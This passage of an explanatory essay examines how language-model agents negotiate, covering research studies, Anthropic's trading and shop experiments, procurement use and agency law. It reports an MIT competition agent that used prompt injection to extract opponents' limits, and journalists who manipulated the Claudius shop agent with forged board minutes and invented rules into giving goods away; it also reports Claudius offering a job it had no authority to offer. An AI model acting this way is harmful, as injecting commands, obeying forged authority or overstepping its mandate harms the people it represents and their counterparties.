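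These agents could bargain well enough. When they had a limit of five to nine turns instead of a clock, they agreed in 98 to 100 per cent of negotiations. Even in the group that closed only 12 deals, the last offers were worth an average of about 19,500 points to the two sides combined, compared with 9,000 if both walked away. The agents usually let the time run out with a good contract on offer.

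An agent that uses a formula like the one Faratin and colleagues published in 1998 cannot lose track of the deadline, because the formula takes the time as an input. Sehgal and colleagues found no equally dependable remedy for language models. Instructions to keep track of the time raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's rate of agreement from about 2 to 36 per cent, but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's. A repeated reminder to act with urgency, which contained no number, worked even better than the countdown for GPT-5.1-chat-latest.

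Among the other models, GPT-4.1 closed 45 per cent of deals without the countdown and 72 per cent with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off closed none either way. GPT-5 reasoned at such length that it averaged only about 2.5 messages per negotiation. The researchers did not test people under the same conditions, and people might also have missed some of these deadlines.

### Bad offers that agents accepted

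Some agents made the opposite mistake and accepted contracts that were worse than no deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. The buyer had private information about demand, while the seller knew only the probabilities. A buyer facing high demand therefore had a reason to act as though demand were low.

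Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy and each side uses Bayes's rule, where possible, to revise its beliefs after seeing the other's moves. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average in this equilibrium, while the language models took 2.98.

The agents agreed in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and, ignoring delay, captured 95.4 per cent of the largest joint profit available. The extra rounds reduced that profit by between 21 and 34 per cent, depending on how quickly deals lost value in the experiment. If a deal loses a tenth of its value each round, one worth 100 in the first round is worth 81 in the third. Liang and Xu treat this loss as a stress test, since a few more messages between programs may cost a real firm very little.

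The weakest tier of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and none for the strongest. For example, a buyer might agree to pay 500 for stock that it can resell for only 450. The agents had the formulas for calculating their profit, so missing information did not cause the weaker models' errors.

A program that calculates the profit before the agent signs would catch these errors, and Liang and Xu consider one necessary for the weakest models. But the program needs a figure for every term. In the machine sale, a program that compared each price with the buyer's limit of 100 would block the package at 120, even if the service contract were worth 25. If the agent supplied its own estimate for the service, the program would have no independent way to check whether that estimate was too high.

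### Trades that agents missed

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, by Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), tested whether agents could find a simple trade. Two agents divided 100 units of A and 100 units of B. One valued each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and the other had the reverse values. If each took all of the good it valued more, their combined value would be 400, the maximum. An equal split of both goods would give 300, or 75 per cent of that.

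The researchers used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, and ran 30 negotiations per model under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents talked freely. When they agreed, both models averaged about 75 to 76 per cent of the maximum, which is hardly better than splitting everything equally. In the second, the agents had to send offers in a fixed format. This raised Scout's average to about 83 per cent but left Llama 3.1 8B at 76.

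The third condition added a program that checked each message against the rules of the negotiation before passing it on. The program made the results less variable but changed the averages only slightly. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that training models to be agreeable may lead them to concede too soon or settle for whatever looks fair. Their experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from weak reasoning, and it provides little evidence about larger models.

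Their experiment also failed to detect some agreements. In the free-conversation condition, a program searched the text for the word "ACCEPT" on a line of its own. It recorded three failures in one set of 30 negotiations, but the researchers read the transcripts and found that two were agreements worded differently. An earlier version of the program had put the agreement rate at 70 per cent, while the true rate for the later set was about 97 per cent.

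This problem would be worse if agents could add terms, because the program would have to recognise that two agents had agreed and also work out exactly what they had agreed to. The fixed format avoids the problem only because it does not allow new terms.

### How the model and its instructions change the deal

An agent may use a value inconsistently even when it is given that value. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Under this rule, a bidder does best to bid exactly what the item is worth to it, which was 90 for the top bidder. Scout bid 90 in all 30 auctions. The smaller Llama model bid 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The right bidder won every time with both models, so the difference was not visible in the final results.

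Liang and Xu found that the choice of model also affects how the two sides divide the profit. When a model negotiated against itself, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. All the agents had the same kind of instructions and aimed to maximise their own profit. The strongest Qwen model kept only 27 per cent of the profit when selling to other companies' models.

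The agents' instructions mattered even more. They included how patient each side was, meaning how much value the deal would lose with every round. Liang and Xu could attribute some of the differences in how agents divided the profit to their design, and these settings explained 90 per cent of that portion. A principal can misstate its patience and may gain by doing so. The agent then bargains on a figure that the principal chose for tactical reasons, so a reader cannot assume that the instructions describe what the principal wants.

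*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries each wrote instructions for an agent based on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated against every other over the price of a chair, a tenancy and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Liang and Xu report 182,812 negotiations and 286 writers for the final version of the study, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to MIT Sloan.

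Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, reached more deals than colder agents but got fewer points when they reached one. Agents instructed to be more dominant got more points from the deals they reached, but created less value for the two sides together.

The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection: it put commands into its messages that the other side's model followed as if they were its own instructions. The commands made opponents reveal what they were prepared to offer. Whenever an opponent proposed something worse than that, the agent asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" Opponents rated it among the worst 4 per cent of agents to deal with, which severely lowered its overall score.

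This weakness matters for unlisted terms because a language-model agent receives the counterparty's claims in the same form as its principal's instructions. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an attack that extracted information, but a seller might use a similar one to insert a false value, for example by writing that the buyer has already priced the service contract at 40. Such a sentence would not change the stored weights of a utility-based agent.

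The overall winner followed instructions to plan before bargaining by ranking its goals, estimating how important each item was, setting a range of acceptable prices and a walk-away point, and considering what the other side might want. In effect, it built its own issue model before making an offer. It reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked in the top few per cent for creating value. But the organisers had built the opportunities for creating value into the scenarios as trade-offs across issues, so the agent did not need to find an issue they had left out.

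### Agreement without a list of issues

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) gave agents no list. Two copies of the model Qwen3-14B received a dilemma and opposed aims, such as spending as little as possible versus investing heavily in the best resources. They had up to seven turns to agree on one plan. Each agent had instructions to pursue its own aim but also to take account of the other's, so they were more cooperative than most buyers and sellers.

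In one dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent had to protect the client's confidentiality and the other to seek justice for the prisoner. They agreed that the therapist should encourage the client to confess to the authorities. Neither agent's aim mentioned this plan, which partly serves both. The model's training data may have included similar answers to similar dilemmas, but human negotiators also borrow ideas.

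After each turn, another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the agents had agreed. Its instructions defined agreement as both agents consenting to the same specific plan, even if they were still discussing details. It had to answer "no" if the agents had agreed only on vague principles or postponed the decision, or if one had given in unwillingly. By this measure, the agents agreed in about 91 per cent of test negotiations at the start of training and about 97 per cent at the end.

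For training, GPT-4o-mini also scored each final plan from 0 to 5, with 0 for a failed negotiation. The scoring instructions explicitly favoured "synthesis", in which everyone gains, over "compromise", in which everyone loses a little. The researchers then had a stronger model, GPT-5.2, compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. GPT-5.2 rated the trained model's handling of the conflict better in 57 or 63 per cent of the comparisons that gave a consistent verdict, depending on how the models generated their text.

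To check the training scores, the researchers had GPT-5.2 score 100 of the same negotiations. It gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini in 28 per cent of cases and was within one point in 82 per cent. The correlation was weak, at 0.24, although plans that GPT-4o-mini scored higher also got higher scores from GPT-5.2 on average. GPT-5.2 agreed with its own earlier scores 91 per cent of the time, so the low agreement between the two models mostly reflects a difference in how they score. The check did not cover the verdicts on whether the agents had agreed, which the 97 per cent figure is based on.

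GPT-5.2's comments on the therapist dilemma are another reason for caution. GPT-5.2 criticised the original model for promising that its plan would ensure the prisoner's release, but it preferred the trained model's answer and called it realistic, although that answer made the same promise. Neither plan can ensure the release, because the client may refuse to confess.

These agents can propose terms that nobody listed. The experiment does not show that the terms were good for the people involved, because nobody recorded how much confidentiality the therapist would give up for a better chance of freeing the prisoner. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise, and that a better evaluation would measure how well each plan satisfied both agents' aims.

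### Why a payoff table cannot measure the ability

The hiring experiment gave exact values to its listed terms but had no way to reward a new one. Suppose the candidate accepts a salary of $41,000 instead of $44,000 in return for working from home two days a week. The lower salary reduces the candidate's score by 1,200 points, and working from home adds nothing because it is not in the table. If a real candidate would have valued working from home at 2,000 points, the agent has made that person 800 points better off, but the trade is scored as a mistake.

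The error can also go the other way. Suppose the manager promises a company car and the candidate accepts the same salary cut. The manager gains 1,200 points and loses none for the car, because it isn't in the manager's table. An agent could therefore score well by giving away things that its principal would have to pay for.

Adding any unlisted term $y$ to a contract $x$ leaves its utility unchanged:

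$$U(x \text{ with } y) = U(x)$$

An agent told to maximise its points should therefore give up nothing in exchange for a new term. If it never proposes one, it may be unable to generate any, or it may be responding correctly to how the researchers will score it.

The offer format in Sehgal's experiment had fields only for the seven listed issues, much like ANAC's template. Liang and Xu gave their agents the payoff formulas and probabilities, and explain that they were testing how well agents act in a known situation, not whether agents can discover the situation.

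The deliberation experiment had the opposite problem: agents could propose anything, but nobody had recorded what any proposal was worth. A judge that reads the final plan can decide whether it sounds like a good solution, but not whether a particular principal gave up too much for it.

### A test with a hidden issue

A better test would keep exact values but hide one of the issues from the agents. In the machine sale, researchers could first record how much the buyer and seller value each term, including a service contract. The agents' instructions would mention only price. The agents would also receive ordinary background documents, such as the buyer's repair bills and a list of the seller's technicians and their current work sites.

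The documents should contain enough information to estimate the value of service without naming service as an issue. For example, they might give the earlier figures for major faults. With those figures, a contract that prevents all major faults is worth 25. If each fault cost 120 instead of 250, the contract would be worth 12.

The offer format would need a free-text field for other terms. People would read those terms before scoring the result, since a program that searches for particular words could miss them.

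The test also needs cases in which adding service is a mistake. Otherwise an agent could do well by suggesting a service contract in every negotiation. The earlier versions of the machine sale would cover the main possibilities:

| Buyer's and seller's limits without service | Worth of service to buyer | Cost of service to seller | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 110 | 25 | 5 | Sale with service, at 115 to 125 |
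| 100 and 110 | 12 | 5 | No sale |
| 110 and 100 | 5 | 20 | Sale without service, at 100 to 110 |

Researchers should score whether an agent raises service, or something else that would do the same job, without a prompt. They should separately score how accurately it prices the term. To measure this, they could privately ask the buyer's agent, before it accepts an offer, for the most it would pay with service and without. If it answers 125 and 100, it values service at 25, which they can compare with the recorded figure.

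They should also calculate the principal's actual gain. In the second version, if a buyer's agent pays 116 for the machine with service because it estimates that service is worth 25, the buyer ends up 4 worse off. The agent has found the hidden issue and made a deal, but the buyer would have done better with an agent that broke off the talks.

Asking the agent for the price several times, in different words, would show whether its valuation is consistent. If the true value is 25, an agent whose estimates average 25 but range from 5 to 45 could easily lose money in a single negotiation. The researchers could also ask the agent to price one year of service and then two, to check that it never values the longer contract less.

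Experimenters could hide the issue from both agents or only from the buyer's. If the seller's agent has information about service, it will probably raise the subject, and the buyer's agent must then judge the worth of a term that the seller has a reason to oversell. An agent might do this well and still never think of a new issue itself. Another version could let the agent ask its principal a few questions, since the best response to a missing value may be to ask for it.

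Two comparisons would make the results easier to interpret. In the first, agents would negotiate with service listed and priced in their instructions. If they earn the buyer 5 on average when service is listed and nothing when it is hidden, the loss comes from failing to find or price the issue, not from poor bargaining. In the second, people would take the same test, which would provide the human baseline that INSPIRE could not.

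The scenarios would have to be new, because the test measures memory if the language model was trained on a published solution that names the missing issue. Sehgal and colleagues adapted both of their scenarios from widely used teaching cases, and a model's training data may include such cases and discussions of how to solve them.

The researchers would also have to decide whether to use invented or real buyers. Inventing a buyer who values service at exactly 25 makes scoring easy but leaves out the uncertainty of real preferences. Real buyers may change their minds during the talks, as Gimpel's students seem to have done over the lift and the balcony. Recording real buyers' valuations before and after the negotiation would show how much of the agents' error came from changes in what the buyers wanted.

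Agents may also propose terms that the researchers did not foresee, such as a month's free trial or payment in instalments. These terms would have no recorded value, so the principals would have to value them afterwards, without being told which agent had suggested each term or how much that agent had paid. Such proposals would test the original question most directly, because the terms would be missing from the researchers' model as well as the agent's.

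## Markets and procurement where agents made real deals

In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had agents trade some of its employees' belongings in a week-long market. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that agents could propose any terms they could put into words, and that the owners then exchanged the goods. The market shows what agents did when no table of points restricted them, although Anthropic did not design it to test unlisted terms.

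### A market without a fixed list of issues

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Their answers went into each agent's instructions, which served as its issue model. Everyone had a budget of $100, and Anthropic afterwards gave each person a gift card for that amount plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent.

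The agents negotiated on Slack, a workplace messaging service. On its turn, an agent could advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. There was no other set negotiation protocol, and agents could not consult their owners or ask them to approve a deal. Anthropic does not recommend using agents this way outside an experiment.

The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, in a market with more than 500 listed items. At least some of this was ordinary haggling. One employee's agent, which he had told to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, advertised for a bicycle. It said it could pay up to $100 and might add some Halloween decorations or paintings in trade. Another agent offered a ten-year-old folding bicycle in need of repair for about $75. The buyer's agent proposed $55, the seller's agent asked for $65, and they agreed on $65.

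The agents discussed the bicycle's condition, but only as a reason to lower the price. Neither suggested that the seller repair it first, and the paintings played no part in the deal. Two agents with only a price range and a concession formula could have reached the same result.

### Who thought of the new terms

In a more unusual deal, one employee's agent offered a free day with her dog. Another employee's agent accepted after a long discussion, and the two employees later met with the dog as agreed.

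The idea for this offer probably came from the dog's owner rather than the agent, since Anthropic explains that some participants wanted their agents to negotiate experiences as well as goods. The second agent may have contributed more, if its principal had never mentioned dogs. But the day with the dog was free, so that agent only had to judge whether its principal would enjoy it, not how much to pay.

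One of the agents apologised for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new home, where it now had a remarkable chair. Anthropic suspects that Claude invented such details because it was playing a person chatting online. These details were harmless, but an invented fact can also change what a term seems to be worth. In the machine sale, if the seller's agent had made up the claim that technicians were nearby, the seller would have promised a service that would cost it much more than 5.

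Another employee told her agent that it could spend up to $5 on a present for itself. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, and the seller's agent agreed. The agent chose the balls without any suggestion from her, but it stayed within the permission and spending limit she had given it. It also couldn't misjudge how much she would like the balls, because they were not for her.

The snowboard purchase is a better test of whether an agent can judge what its principal wants. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard, and when he collected it, he found it was the same model as one he already owned. The agent had guessed his taste very accurately but lacked the information that he already had that snowboard.

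Suppose an agent's principal already owns a snowboard. He would pay 80 for another if he had none, but only 10 for a spare. If the agent values the new one at 80 and buys it for 50, it will count a gain of 30, but he will be 40 worse off. The buyer's agent in the machine sale could make the same mistake. Its estimate of 25 for a service contract might be right for most firms with no technicians, but the buyer may already have a contract with someone else.

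None of the cases Anthropic describes from this market clearly shows an agent saving a deal by adding a term of its own. The dog and the present both began with something a principal had said, and the snowboard was an ordinary item for sale. A few memorable stories also can't show how often agents added smaller terms, such as delivery to someone's desk, among the 186 deals.

### Better prices that owners did not notice

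Anthropic ran the market four times with the same participants, and only one run led to real exchanges. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. An analysis of all four runs found that, for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Opus sold the folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

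Anthropic randomized which model each agent used but could not randomize which deals the agents made. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, the broader analysis may overstate how much they gained from bargaining alone.

The participants saw little difference between the deals made by Opus agents and those made by Haiku agents. They rated fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) through 4 (balanced) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the deals averaged 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight people were represented by Opus in one mixed run and by Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without being told which model had represented them, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that chance could easily explain.

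People can give similar fairness ratings to different prices without misjudging their deals. If the bicycle's owner would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $70, both $38 and $65 leave each side better off, and both may seem fair. But the ratings would be a poor way to detect that an agent had bargained badly. Owners who didn't notice a few dollars' difference on a used bicycle would probably find it harder to judge the price of an unfamiliar term, because they would have nothing to compare it with.

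Some participants asked their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem generous to their colleagues. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also started by asking for about $26 more. Once Anthropic accounted for this, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on selling prices. They also had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid.

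This is weak evidence that instructions don't matter. The participants chose their own instructions, and 69 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. In the much larger MIT competition, agents told to be dominant did get more points from their deals.

The choice of participants also makes the results hard to generalise. They worked for the company that made the agents, volunteered to let them trade, and spent money the company gave them. They would also meet the other side at the office. If an agent overpaid, its owner lost a few dollars of a gift card, so owners' willingness to accept the result is weak evidence of how a firm would react to a bad supply contract. In the survey, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service, but their answers did not commit them to paying.

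The market also had no comparison group of employees trading for themselves. Employees might have found more inventive deals than the agents did, or they might have left most of their things unsold because haggling was too much trouble.

### How much an agent learns from a short chat

The agent that bought the snowboard lacked one fact about its principal. In September 2026, a more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap*, measured how well agents understood the people they represented. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and told Claude, in a short chat, what they liked to read. Their agents then tried to swap the books for ones the employees would enjoy. *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report by Realtid, puts the number of participants at 201.

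Each participant also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared this ranking with the agent's. After a five-minute chat, the agent put 61 per cent of pairs in the same order as the participant, or about 27 of the 45 possible pairs. Guessing would have got 22 or 23 right. Anthropic reasonably considers the agent's result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agent still got about 18 pairs wrong.

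Pricing an unlisted term is harder than ranking books in two ways. The participants had talked about their reading, but nobody has discussed an unlisted term with the agent. A ranking also gives no amounts, so an agent might correctly judge that a buyer would prefer a service contract to a longer guarantee and still not know whether the contract is worth 12 or 25.

In another way, predicting what a deal is worth may be easier for business contracts. Taste in novels is hard to predict, while a firm's repair bills can be good evidence of what service is worth to it. The 61 per cent figure therefore can't be carried over to business contracts, but it can illustrate what such accuracy would mean. Suppose that 61 per cent of the new packages an agent accepts are good for its principal and the rest are bad. If a good package gains 5 and a bad one loses 5, the agent gains 0.61 × 5 − 0.39 × 5 = 1.1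 per package on average. If a bad one loses 10, it loses 0.85 on average.

A counterparty can make this worse by choosing what to propose. A seller who notices that buyers' agents overvalue service contracts will offer many of them, so a larger share of the packages the agents accept will be bad.

The agents traded books well, but Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the participants. Better tactics could have closed only a small part of the gap. Another five minutes of conversation with its principal, or permission to ask a question during the trading, might have helped an agent serve that person more than tougher bargaining would have.

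The researchers also reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. They told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to help everyone get a book they liked. Realtid reports that the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing an agent's model from Haiku to Opus made about six times as much difference. A stronger model might bargain better or work out more about a person from the same chat.

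Some of the cooperative agents knowingly accepted a worse swap so that everyone would get a book, according to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, a Russian news report. Kersten and Mallory's compassionate negotiator made a similar sacrifice, but had not planned it before meeting the other party. The agents had instructions to care about the other readers, which makes their concessions easier to predict. But the reader who gets the worse book may not have wanted to be so generous.

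### A shop that gave way too easily

The colleagues in these markets had little reason to trick one another's agents, but customers in an earlier Anthropic experiment tricked an agent for fun. In that experiment, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had a Claude agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack.

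In the first phase, in 2025, customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and some got items for free. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking the cost. Anthropic also reports that a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. Together, the overly generous deals and the missed profit suggest that Claudius was not comparing offers with costs at all.

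Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, which used newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock. When a customer asked for a new product, it had instructions to research the price and delivery time before answering. Its quotes became higher and more realistic, and the shop lost money in far fewer weeks.

This is a practical way to price something that was not on the original list, but it works better for costs than for benefits. A seller's agent can ask a supplier what a new product costs, but a buyer's agent can look up how much its principal would benefit from the product only if the principal has left some record of it.

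Anthropic also gave Claudius a supervisor, a second agent called Seymour Cash, to make it more disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But the supervisor approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, while discounts cost only part of it.

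The second phase also produced two clear examples of agents writing terms that nobody had listed. In the first, a product engineer asked whether the shop would agree now on a price for a large amount of onions in January. The supervisor proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the midpoint of one supplier's estimated range. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the difference to the shop.

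The customer suggested fixing the price, but the supervisor worked out how the contract would operate. The contract was quite well drafted but hard to defend as a deal for the shop. If onions cost $0.80 in January, the shop would pay 400 × $0.15 = $60, and if they cost $0.50, it would receive $60. It would sell no onions and charge no fee, so it would only be betting on the price. The supervisor cancelled the contract after another employee pointed out that it was also illegal, because a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

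In the second case, an employee reported that people were stealing from the fridge. Claudius, on its own initiative, suggested that this employee become the shop's security officer and offered $10 an hour. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's legal minimum. When someone objected, Claudius replied that the supervisor would need to approve it.

Both cases show that language-model agents can easily come up with unlisted terms, even fairly complicated ones. In both, people had to point out that the agent lacked the legal knowledge or authority to agree to them.

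Anthropic's employees grew tired of testing Claudius, so the company let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try. In an article republished by the Greek news site To Vima, one of them recounts that Claudius ordered a live fish and gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 it had agreed to buy for "marketing purposes".

PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that nearly 70 journalists took part and twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero, first by convincing it to embrace its "communist roots" and later by showing it forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended its supervisor's authority. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that Claudius and its supervisor both accepted the forgery without question, and that the shop lost more than $1,000 within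 three weeks. In an extract quoted by FlowingData, a journalist told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He demanded that Claudius stop charging for goods, and it did.

The appeal to communism changed what Claudius was trying to achieve, although the shop's owners still wanted a profit. The forged minutes changed who it thought was in charge, and the invented rule changed what it thought it was allowed to do. A utility-based agent with a fixed minimum price would have ignored all three tricks, but it would also have ignored a genuine change of policy until someone updated its numbers.

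Anthropic suspects that the shop's agents gave in because they were trained to be helpful, so they behaved more like a friend than a business. If so, unlisted terms would be especially risky. A helpful agent can at least compare a price offer with its costs, but when a customer proposes something new, it may have nothing to counter its tendency to please.

The journalists were trying to break the shop, so their success does not show how often ordinary customers would exploit it. Anthropic reports that the second-phase agents dealt much better with customers acting in good faith. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But suppliers and buyers don't always act in good faith either, and they have more to gain than the shop's customers did.

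### Software that negotiates with suppliers

Large companies already use automated negotiators for deals with much higher stakes. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone among the firms that use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. The trade publication describes the contracts as binding and says the agents handle more deals than any human team could. It also reports that companies' rules for what agents may do still lag behind their use.

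This shows that firms will let software commit them to contracts, which the trade in used snowboards could not show. It does not show that the software goes beyond its issue model. A retailer's software could make thousands of real contracts while bargaining only over the two issues it was given, the discount and the number of days before payment, within limits set by the purchasing staff.

Procurement deals can shed light on unlisted terms only if we know which terms the software can discuss and what happens when a supplier proposes another. Suppose a supplier offers a 1 per cent discount on goods worth 100,000, but would give 3 per cent if the retailer collected them. Software limited to discounts and payment dates has to settle for 1 per cent or pass the suggestion to a person. If collection would cost the retailer only 500, rejecting the suggestion would leave it 1,500 worse off than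 accepting.

Software that could accept the offer would need data on the cost of collection. If that cost were 3,000, the extra discount of 2,000 would leave the retailer 1,000 worse off. The deal would still count as one of the software's best in a report that measured only discounts. Average savings figures, particularly those from companies that sell the software, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the buyer gave in return.

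## Who answers for a term the principal never specified

If the retailer's software had agreed to collect the goods and left the retailer 1,000 worse off, the retailer would want to know whether it had to honour the deal and whether anyone else should bear the loss. Courts have long dealt with both questions for human agents. Much of that law can apply to software, but part of it depends on being able to sue the agent.

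### When a human agent exceeds instructions

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often follow, an agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by what the principal has said or done. This includes steps that the task requires but the principal didn't mention. A clerk sent to buy a machine can agree on a delivery date, because the firm has to receive the machine. The clerk's authority to agree to a service contract is less clear, because the firm can own the machine without one.

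An agent has apparent authority when something the principal did leads the counterparty to reasonably believe that the agent is authorized. If a firm introduces the clerk as its purchasing manager, and purchasing managers usually order service along with machines, the seller can hold the firm to a service contract. A private instruction not to buy service makes no difference if the seller had no reason to know of it. But the clerk cannot create this authority just by claiming to have it.

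If the clerk had neither kind of authority, the firm can still approve the deal afterwards, which is called ratification. To ratify, the firm must know the important facts, accept the whole deal, and act before the seller withdraws.

A clerk who signs without authority can also be personally liable. By signing for the firm, he implicitly promises the seller that he has the authority to do so. At the earlier price of 120 for the machine with service, the seller expected to gain 5 and could claim that amount from the clerk. If apparent authority binds the firm to the deal, the firm can claim its own loss from him. Few firms would sue a clerk over 5, but he knows before he signs that they can discipline or dismiss him.

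### What changes when the agent is software

The *Restatement*'s commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so in law they are not agents. A program has no money and cannot appear in court, so neither the seller nor the firm can recover anything from it. The loss stays with one of them unless they have a claim against a third party.

The other rules need less adjustment. Actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief, but a court could instead ask how a reasonable person would have understood the instructions, a test that works equally well whether a clerk or a language model received them.

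Apparent authority depends on the principal's conduct and the counterparty's belief, so it doesn't require the agent to be a person. Sellers know roughly what a purchasing manager can sign, but there is no comparable custom for negotiating software. Some programs can agree only to a discount and a payment date, while others can write any term. Ratification is awkward in theory because there is no legal agent whose act the firm could approve. In practice, the firm can accept the deal itself if the seller is still willing.

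In a 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales raised the more radical option of giving some AI systems legal personality, which companies already have. But the seller could recover 5 from a program only if the program had 5. Someone would have to fund or insure the program, and legislators could make that person or company liable directly.

### The rules for automated contracts

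The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for US states, uses "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Section 14 contains three rules. In the version published in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or what terms resulted. A person and an electronic agent can also form one, for example when the person clicks a button knowing that this will complete the purchase. The third rule, which appears in the Ohio text on Trellis' *Automated transaction*, leaves the contract's terms to the law that would otherwise apply.

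Section 14 therefore prevents the machine's buyer from getting out of the contract just because nobody at the firm read the service clause. It doesn't settle whether that clause became part of the contract, or whether the buyer can undo the deal because of a mistake. Section 10 gives some protection to people who make errors when dealing with a program, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10, if the program gave them no chance to correct the error. It leaves a program's own errors to the ordinary law of mistake.

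The drafters were thinking mainly of programs that follow preset rules. In their comments, they recognised that later programs might act autonomously and suggested that courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

The law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that the District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted the Act. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York, prevents a party from challenging a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

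The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, published by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) with a guide for lawmakers, deals directly with that attribution. UNCITRAL adopted the text in July 2024 for states to use in their own legislation, and it has no legal force until they enact it. It covers any computer system that can act without a person's review, including non-deterministic systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input.

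Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, perhaps in the rules of a trading platform, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. A party cannot deny that an action was its own solely because the result was unexpected.

When another company runs the system, it may be unclear who used it. UNCITRAL suggests considering who deployed it, who controlled its settings and who benefited, among other factors. In Anthropic's employee market, the company chose the models and ran the agents, while the employees would benefit from the sales. UNCITRAL wrote Article 7 with such outside providers in mind, so a court would probably attribute the sale of the folding bicycle to its owner.

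Attribution still doesn't determine who has to pay for a loss. Article 8 goes further and can release a party from an action that its system took. The other party cannot rely on the action if two conditions hold:

1. The party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

States can leave this article out. Some participants in the drafting thought existing law was enough and a special rule might interfere with it, while others thought some countries would find the rule useful. Parties can also agree on a different rule.

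The first condition is hard to apply to agents known for inventing terms. A shop owner who has read about Claudius should expect that a similar agent might offer somebody a job, but might still not expect it to offer a particular customer a job as a security officer. UNCITRAL requires an objective judgement about the particular action in all the circumstances, but does not settle how specific the expectation has to be. If a general expectation of surprises is enough, Article 8 will give little protection to anyone whose agent is known for inventing terms.

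Article 10 prevents a party from using the software as an excuse for breaking the law. If someone had accepted Claudius's job offer at less than California's minimum wage, the shop could not have avoided the wage law by blaming the program.

### Who has adopted the UN text

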